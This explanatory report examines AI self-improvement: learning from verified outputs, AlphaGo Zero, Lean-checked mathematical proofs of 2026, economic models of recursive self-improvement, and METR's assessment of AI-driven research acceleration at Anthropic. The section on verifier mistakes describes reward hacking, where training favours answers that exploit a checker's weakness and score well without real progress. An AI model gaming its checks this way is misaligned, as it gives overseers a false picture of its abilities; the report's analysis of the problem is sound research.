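A labeler that already knows the answers can only bring a model up to the labeler's level. But a model might still improve by learning from its own output, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work.

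If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If a perfect verifier marks each attempt and developers train the model only on those that pass, every training example is correct, even though the model is usually wrong. The data-processing inequality no longer blocks improvement, because the training data now depend on the verifier as well as the model. Each verdict supplies about 0.29 bits of information when the success rate is 5%, and one bit when it is 50%. At 0%, the verdicts supply no information, and there are no correct attempts to train on.

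A model can also check its own answers, by marking them true or false or by rating their quality. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats self-improvement as driven by the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers. Improvement slows as the gap narrows. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small model, became more accurate on two sets of mathematics problems while its uncertainty fell. The same weights produced both the answers and the judgments of them, so the model improved by making better use of information it already contained.

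*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems does not naturally make it better at checking answers, even on the same task, so training the solver alone may not reopen the gap between checking and solving. Models trained only to check, however, also became significantly better at solving. A loop that trains both skills may therefore get further than one that trains only the solver, but it still has no way to catch a mistake that the model makes both when solving and when checking.

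### Games, proofs and programs

The cleanest success is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used no human games and worked like this:

1. A neural network looks at the board, assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win.
2. A search program tries out many continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
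3. The system plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the choice the search made, and its forecast is closer to the actual result.

The better network then makes the next search better. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that after millions of games over a few days, the system could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. The rules of Go are a perfect verifier that takes almost no compute to run. Self-play also supplies problems of the right difficulty, since the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

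Formal mathematics has a similar verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small piece of code called the kernel does this using basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Because the kernel follows fixed rules, it rejects a proof with a gap even if the argument sounds plausible.

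Ordinary programs are harder to check because a test covers only what its writer thought of. For example, if a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

For many other abilities, nobody has a quick or easy check. Someone who predicts how a school reform will affect adult earnings must wait decades for the result. Research taste, the ability to choose questions worth asking, is also hard to check, because a project may take a year and its success depends on much more than the choice of question. The agents in the experiment with unpublished conference papers lacked research taste. Scientific American also found that, with the systems of late 2025, people still had to decide which changes counted as progress.

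Computers can check a growing range of things, though. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that human experts had been reading for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find.

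### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a model is right on 5% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the new training data are wrong. If the model is right half the time, the same verifier accepts 500 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, which is probably good enough. A verifier that works well on easy problems can be useless on hard ones, and a system that keeps improving will keep moving to harder problems.

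If the verifier has a weakness, answers that exploit it score well, and training makes such answers more common. The model learns to score well without getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

A search that keeps the highest-scoring variant of an agent can appear to make progress even when no variant is better than the others. If 100 variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 2.5 points above the true level on average.

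In the third round of A-Evolve-Training, the agents sharply raised the internal score they were working on without doing anything improper, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. Without the leaderboard, that round would have looked like the best of the four.

Even when Lean code passes, it may not verify the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof about the equations of fluid flow together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. But if developers trained a model by rewarding its written arguments when the accompanying Lean code passed, they would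 be rewarding text that nobody had checked.

### Can optimisation produce new concepts?

Even a perfect verifier would leave open who decides what to verify. In his October 2026 essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues that present systems improve at objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next token or writing faster code. The great changes in science, he argues, replaced the framework in which people stated their objectives. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score.

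His best example is the equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. A system rewarded only for settling the question would have received the full reward for Abel's proof and nothing more for finding Galois's theory.

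Klainerman also argues that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the imagination that led to them. As he partly acknowledges in a note, this argument is less convincing for systems that train on their own attempts, since those include false starts and corrections.

A more general reply is that optimising for one thing can create abilities that nobody specified. Natural selection did not select for the ability to discover calculus, yet it produced humans, who discovered it. Klainerman allows for unexpected abilities "within a prescribed space of possibilities" and asks those who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how the process would get beyond that space. The request is fair, but the lack of an explanation does not show that the process cannot get beyond it.

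Concepts could also be given a rough score. A good definition shortens many proofs, so a system could be rewarded for definitions that shorten a large library of existing proofs. Galois's ideas might score well by that standard. It is an open question whether optimising for this score would produce deep ideas or just clever abbreviations.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November, after the essay appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no version written for people to read.

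The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Their procedure is a good example of how to make a verifier hard to fool:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge had not supplied his own version of the problem.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
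- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Two of the checkers are also mathematically guaranteed not to pass an invalid argument, provided the axioms of set theory hold. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version.

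The other results of the autumn have weaker support. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, together with Torres, give this picture:

| Claim | Announced | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations (Navier–Stokes) can break down when an outside force acts | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof public; the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, called the problem "apparently" settled |
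| Hundreds of results in many fields | OpenAI, 6 October | By 12 November, nobody had run the full set of Lean checks on many of them |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be | OpenAI, 26 October | Proofs public; still awaiting independent review when announced |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists whom OpenAI convened accepted it on 10 November; Lean proof public, written proof withheld |
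| Fluid equations can break down with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Not yet fully checkable, because a data file is missing |

These results make it hard to argue that a language model can only recombine familiar arguments in routine ways. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution probably needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof should contain one or the other. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says it is too early to tell, because the proof is long and rough. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like a new connection than a new kind of mathematics, though it could contain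 both.

People also contributed a lot. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Buckmaster credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his work with Alpöge on fluids. But most of the October results reportedly came from a single prompt, so a model can sometimes find its own approach once someone has stated the problem.

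Klainerman's narrower claim has therefore not yet been refuted. No independently checked result of 2026 shows an AI system inventing a framework that mathematicians have since used elsewhere, as they used Galois's. Finding out whether one of these proofs contains such a framework could take years, because people first have to understand the proofs. The broader suggestion that optimisation must stay within existing ideas looks weaker than it did in October.

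The proofs show that search combined with a strict verifier can reach results that no training text contained, but they also do not show a model improving itself. To test for self-improvement, one could compare the present model with a successor trained on the new proofs, as suggested for AlphaEvolve.

### Closed loops and contact with the world

A model can improve at a task by learning from its own output if the task's rules can be programmed and its answers can be checked accurately with little computation. Board games and formal proof meet both conditions. So does making a program run faster without changing its output, at least where the checks cover every kind of input. In these areas, the supply of human text sets no obvious limit on improvement, because the model can generate new problems and learn from the results of the checks.

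A model can't learn a drug's side effects, last week's election result or whether customers like a product by practising in such a loop, because someone has to measure these things or ask. Simulators are an intermediate case. A simulated robot can practise walking for years of simulated time, but it will learn the simulator's errors along with the physics. Even mathematics benefits from outside evidence if people want it to describe the real world. Klainerman thinks people can learn little about real fluids from OpenAI's fluid solution, because the flow it constructs is highly unphysical and probably unstable.

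AI research needs both kinds of learning. An agent can find out whether a change to the training code makes a model predict unseen text better, with no person involved, but it has to run the experiment because nobody can reliably calculate the answer in advance. Only people can tell it whether they find the new model more useful. The experiments are also slow compared with self-play. Two programs can finish a game of Go in seconds, while the only certain way to see how a method works at full size may be to train a model on thousands of chips for months.

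## Whether self-improvement could accelerate without limit

An AI system that is better at research may need fewer experiments, or fewer resources for each one, so the next improvement could come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which could make each new one take longer to find. Premise 2, that the gains compound without soon reaching a limit, depends on which effect is stronger and for how long.

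### Four meanings of "unbounded"

People who call self-improvement unbounded may have any of these in mind:

- Growth with no upper limit. Capability eventually passes any level that anyone names, but this may take a very long time. Something that grows by one unit a year has no upper limit, yet after a century it is growing by only about 1% a year.
- Steady exponential growth. Capability keeps doubling in the same amount of time, like money at a fixed interest rate.
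- Growth that keeps accelerating. Each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Good's intelligence explosion.
- Growth to a very high but finite ceiling. Capability levels off, but so far above human ability that the levelling off makes little difference to people.

These can overlap, since growth might accelerate for years and then run into a ceiling.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth in AI capability that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. They add that machines could do all the research without causing self-sustaining acceleration or an intelligence explosion if ideas got harder to find too quickly or some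 other input ran short.

### The standard model

The usual model of AI progress comes from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let S be software capability, measured so that doubling S is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run. Let R be research effort. Then

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1 − β).

The left-hand side is the speed at which S increases. The other symbols mean:

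- k sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a month of work always brings the same percentage improvement. At β = 1, the same month of work brings half that percentage once S has doubled.

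Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Research effort is then proportional to S, so S can take the place of R. Dividing both sides by S gives

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ − β).

How the growth rate changes as S rises depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, which makes growth exponential, and falls if r is below 1. When λ = 1, r is also the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, so people can try to estimate it from the history of human research.

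For example, let λ = 1 and let the first doubling take 6 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years | about 550 years |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
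| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months | 50 months |

Acceleration would be hard to spot at first. After five doublings, r = 1.2 is only six months ahead of r = 1, and measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide that gap. After twenty doublings, the gap is nearly six years.

At r = 0.7, S also grows without limit, roughly as time to the power 2.3, so it eventually passes every level. This growth is "unbounded" in the weakest sense, but most people in this debate call it a fizzle.

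Progress that eventually fizzles out can still start fast. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of r = 0.7 with a first doubling of one month. Software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year before slowing substantially. Forethought thinks a fast start is plausible because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that could train a leading model in early 2025 could then use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. If those copies were good researchers, the doubling time might initially fall from about six months to one or two months, whatever the value of r.

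At r = 1.2, the doubling times of 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on add up to 55 months, even over infinitely many doublings, so S in the formula becomes infinite at that point. This is not a prediction, because chips can do only a finite number of calculations. By the 46th doubling, which would take about a day, the same chips would have to do the work of some 35 trillion times as many AI researchers as at the start. Long before then, k, λ or β would have to change. An r above 1 means that growth speeds up while the conditions behind that r last, but the formula does not show how long they will last.

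### Estimates of r

On a steady trend, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power a program needs to reach a given result. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for several kinds of software, often using the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. Forethought reports these central estimates:

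| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even these data do not rule out a value below 1, at which progress would slow down. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for language models is as high or higher. Forethought concludes that software efficiency is probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which would make r greater than 1.

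The estimates could be too high. Researchers in 2022 had far more computing power for their experiments than researchers in 2012. If that power counts as research effort, effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and r is lower than in the table. The estimates also depend on the choice of fields. A survey of algorithms in general, which Forethought also cites, found that for problems with very large datasets, close to half of all families of algorithms had hardly improved in decades.

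These estimates could also be too low, because they measure efficiency and leave out new abilities. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, made it useful for tasks that no earlier model could do at any price, and nobody knows how many doublings that should count as.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accept that much of the probability lies above 1 but consider the data weak and the models misspecified. They recommend targeted experiments as the best way forward. This seems right, because more statistical work on the same history cannot separate the researchers' contribution from that of the chips they used.

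### How strong the loop was in 2026

The model above assumes that AI systems do all the research, so doubling S doubles research effort. While people still do much of the work, doubling S less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and eight other economists extended the model to cover this case.

Their main tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another brings about. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. After some rearranging, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

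r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1.

Under full automation on fixed chips, the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, as before.

To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes like this:

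1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. So did the number of staff at leading companies and the supply of chips. That makes r about 1.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, judging by how scores rise with computing power.
3. With r at 1, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort. Each point would therefore have to add about 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, each point added about 9%.

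On these figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised research productivity by nearly half, but productivity would have had to double for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet self-sustaining, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

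The result is sensitive to r, however. One estimate that the economists list, which includes every stage of development, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. If Claude had really made staff only twice as productive, each point would have added about 4%, which is too little in either case. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

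The 9% is also an average since February 2025. If the benefit of each point has been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, the latest points were worth more than 9% and the earliest ones less. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. "Not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but nobody has directly measured the factor it depends on most.

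The paper describes two more loops. More efficient ways to run a model let the same chips support more AI researchers, and this could make the system accelerate even when the core loop alone falls just short of doing so. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for data and chips. That loop is slower because it depends on factories and power stations as well as code.

### Experiments need chips

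Better software can increase the number of automated AI researchers, but it does not add chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Suppose research effort is proportional to N^0.4 · E^0.6, where N is the number of AI researchers and E is the computing power for experiments. If E is fixed, doubling N increases research effort by only 32%, and r would have to be above 2.5 for growth to accelerate. None of the estimates above for AI fields is that high. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

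Forethought replies that algorithmic progress also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so a laboratory in 2019 could run 44 such experiments with the computing power that one needed in 2012. In the example, if the software gain that doubles N also halves the computing power needed for every experiment, E effectively doubles too, and the threshold for r is 1 again.

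That reply works if researchers can learn about large models from small, cheap experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, and raising it further has no effect.

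But the history may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that make good use of them. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do. It is hard to say how many such methods exist, because few of the best-funded researchers have needed them.

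In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental computing to measure how well each can replace the other, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option they suggest is asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

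Training a new model from scratch takes months, which is another obstacle to accelerating progress. Forethought again answers that more efficient training can shorten the runs. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can either make an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. Accelerating progress would require using part of the gain for each.

### The slowest step

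People may remain necessary for some part of the research, such as choosing which questions to pursue, and the time they take would limit how fast the whole process could go. If AI systems take over steps that used to take 90% of a project's time, the project can finish at most ten times faster, even if the AI systems complete those steps instantly.

However, the maximum speed-up rises quickly as automation nears completion. It is a hundredfold when 99% of the work is automated and a thousandfold at 99.9%. People could also move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which Forethought expects to happen well before full automation. The bottleneck could therefore hold progress back for years and then disappear fairly quickly, so slow progress beforehand would not be good evidence that it is permanent.

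Something similar can happen within the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost of training by a factor of 1.98, and further work on it can never bring that factor to 2. Other parts of the software have little room for improvement. If the code that carries out calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI starts to help with the next bottleneck.

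An experiment at METR suggests how a spurt of progress might end. Cunningham, Manish Shetty and others gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work on this costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, as if they had used up the easy improvements and couldn't find the harder ones. The curve for the agents comes from a single run. A more capable model would presumably find more improvements, so the experiment is better evidence about spending more on the same agent than about improving the agent itself.

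Self-improvement could also accelerate in only some domains. AI systems might rapidly get better at optimising code, mathematics and games, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at running a hospital or judging a business plan. The core loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so a runaway loop in AI research might stop well short of superintelligence, which under premise 5 requires superiority in virtually all domains. The loop might also produce a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and progress would then spread to other domains.

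### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Many people take this as an argument against an intelligence explosion, since AI research probably has the same problem.

The standard model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which it represents as any β above zero. Growth can still accelerate if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Forethought shows this with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though ideas got harder to find. If it takes six papers,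 they need three months, and progress slows down.

The objection is stronger as a claim that β will rise. Any estimate of r comes from a period when the field was younger than it will be after twenty more doublings. The data don't show whether the later doublings will resemble the earlier ones, and new approaches such as neural networks have sometimes made more easy improvements possible.

### Data and hardware instead of cleverness

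Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replies to the version of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes the rate at which intelligence I increases as

dI/dt = O/R,

where O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R here stands for recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If O grows in proportion to I and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also increase with intelligence. If it does so in proportion, the two increases cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

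In the standard model with λ = 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1 and Benthall's alternative to r = 0.5. This part of the disagreement is therefore about the value of r, and Benthall rightly calls his objection "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

His more original argument concerns prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He describes an ideal predictor with Bayes' rule:

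P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D).

The predictor starts with a prior, P(H), which is how likely it considers a hypothesis H before it sees the data D. It then updates that figure according to how well H explains the data. Benthall finds four ways to predict better:

- Calculate the update more accurately. This stops helping once the calculation is exact.
- Calculate it faster. The speed of the hardware sets the limit.
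- Start with a better prior. By definition the prior contains whatever the system did not learn from data, so the system has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- Get better data. This has no obvious limit, but the system has to interact with the world.

Benthall argues that a system can do little by only rewriting its own code. To predict much better, it needs more hardware and data, and both may get harder to acquire as it grows. He concludes that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and its storage.

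Accuracy and speed do have limits, but the argument does not show that those limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. GPT-2 therefore did not come near the best possible use of its hardware, and current programs may not either. The argument about priors depends partly on definitions. The design of a neural network works much like a prior, since it makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and researchers improve it by running experiments. Benthall could count the results of those experiments as data, but a system can generate them on its own computers.

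Benthall's emphasis on data has held up better. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered text and the expensive data that companies use in later stages of training. If he is right, part of that 700-fold gain came from better data, which supports Benthall. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss a related objection, that today's systems improve mainly by training on more data and that this will not lead to recursive self-improvement. They reply that some new development could immediately create a self-improving system. That is possible, but their reply gives no reason to expect such a development.

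A stronger answer is that AI systems can produce some of the data themselves by filtering text, writing practice problems and building simulated environments. Filtering old text probably gives a one-time gain, while companies are only beginning to learn how to build good environments. Benthall's limit still applies to facts that only measurement can supply. How far a software-only loop can go will therefore depend partly on whether AI research mostly needs data that AI systems can produce or data that must be measured.

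### Ceilings in physics and mathematics

Physics rules out infinite growth. The speed of light, quantum noise and the energy needed for computation limit what a computer of a given size can do, and only a finite amount of matter is within reach to build computers from. Yampolskiy treats these limits as indisputable and argues that limits on software may be the larger obstacle.

Some tasks have a best possible solution. Computers have solved checkers, so no future intelligence will play it better. Other problems have no general solution, however clever the solver. Others can be solved in principle but take too long. If a problem of size n needs 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that many practical problems, such as finding the best timetable for a large school, have no fast method that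 always works. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which would shift some of these limits without removing them if it holds up.

These results concern perfect answers to the hardest cases. A school, for example, needs only a good timetable for its actual pupils, and existing programs often find one. People face the same mathematical limits as machines, so the limits leave plenty of room for a machine to outperform people.

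Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that improve themselves with no outside input. Each program in the series writes the next, so anyone with the first program and the number n can reconstruct the nth program by running the series. Describing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the millionth program contains at most about 20 bits of information that the first did not. As an objection, the proof has the same weakness as the data-processing inequality, because it limits how much information a program contains but not how well the program uses it.

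Yampolskiy offers a proof that a program cannot gain the ability to solve a new problem by rewriting itself. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Because the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if time and resources don't matter. A program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem could spend a week rewriting itself and then solve it in a day. The original program could already solve the problem in principle, but rewriting itself cuts the time from a thousand years to eight days.

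Yampolskiy's more practical worry is that errors build up. A bug that does no visible harm can pass from one version to the next, as mutations do in living things, until several together impair the system's work or its ability to evaluate its successors. Outside tests can catch some of these bugs, but he notes that nobody yet knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Self-improvement might therefore stop long before it reaches any physical limit, because the system can no longer distinguish improvements from mistakes.

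Yampolskiy concedes that present systems are probably very far below the ultimate ceilings, and that a system close to them would seem superintelligent to people. How soon software could get there depends much more on r than on the exact height of the ceiling. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, software in the earlier example would get close to it in a little over four years at r = 1.2. At r = 0.7 it would take more than five centuries, and other conditions would almost certainly have changed by then.

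## How much AI now speeds up its own development

How close the loop is to sustaining itself depends heavily on how much current AI systems add to research. Cunningham and colleagues had to base that number on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on the question after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

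For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including some data on unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Donations fund METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

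METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. A marked acceleration would have been surprising, because improvements get harder to find and past progress depended on ever more computing power. METR therefore thought a company would probably need a large increase in some other input to speed up noticeably.

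The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models were dated from the day most employees could start using them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

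### How firm the figure is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not in the choice of models. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

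These are the main estimates, including two that Anthropic gave in system cards, the technical documents that it publishes with its models:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
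| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment also draws on interviews and unpublished data. Most of the METR staff on the project shared it, but not all.

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

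The unreleased models also make a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate. A single jump could come from one good idea, whereas a feedback loop should make progress faster for as long as it keeps working. But the unreleased models are few and recent, and outsiders cannot test them.

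The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the two explanations METR considered. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison between companies misleading.

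Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its rate then was 20% below normal, its recent progress would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

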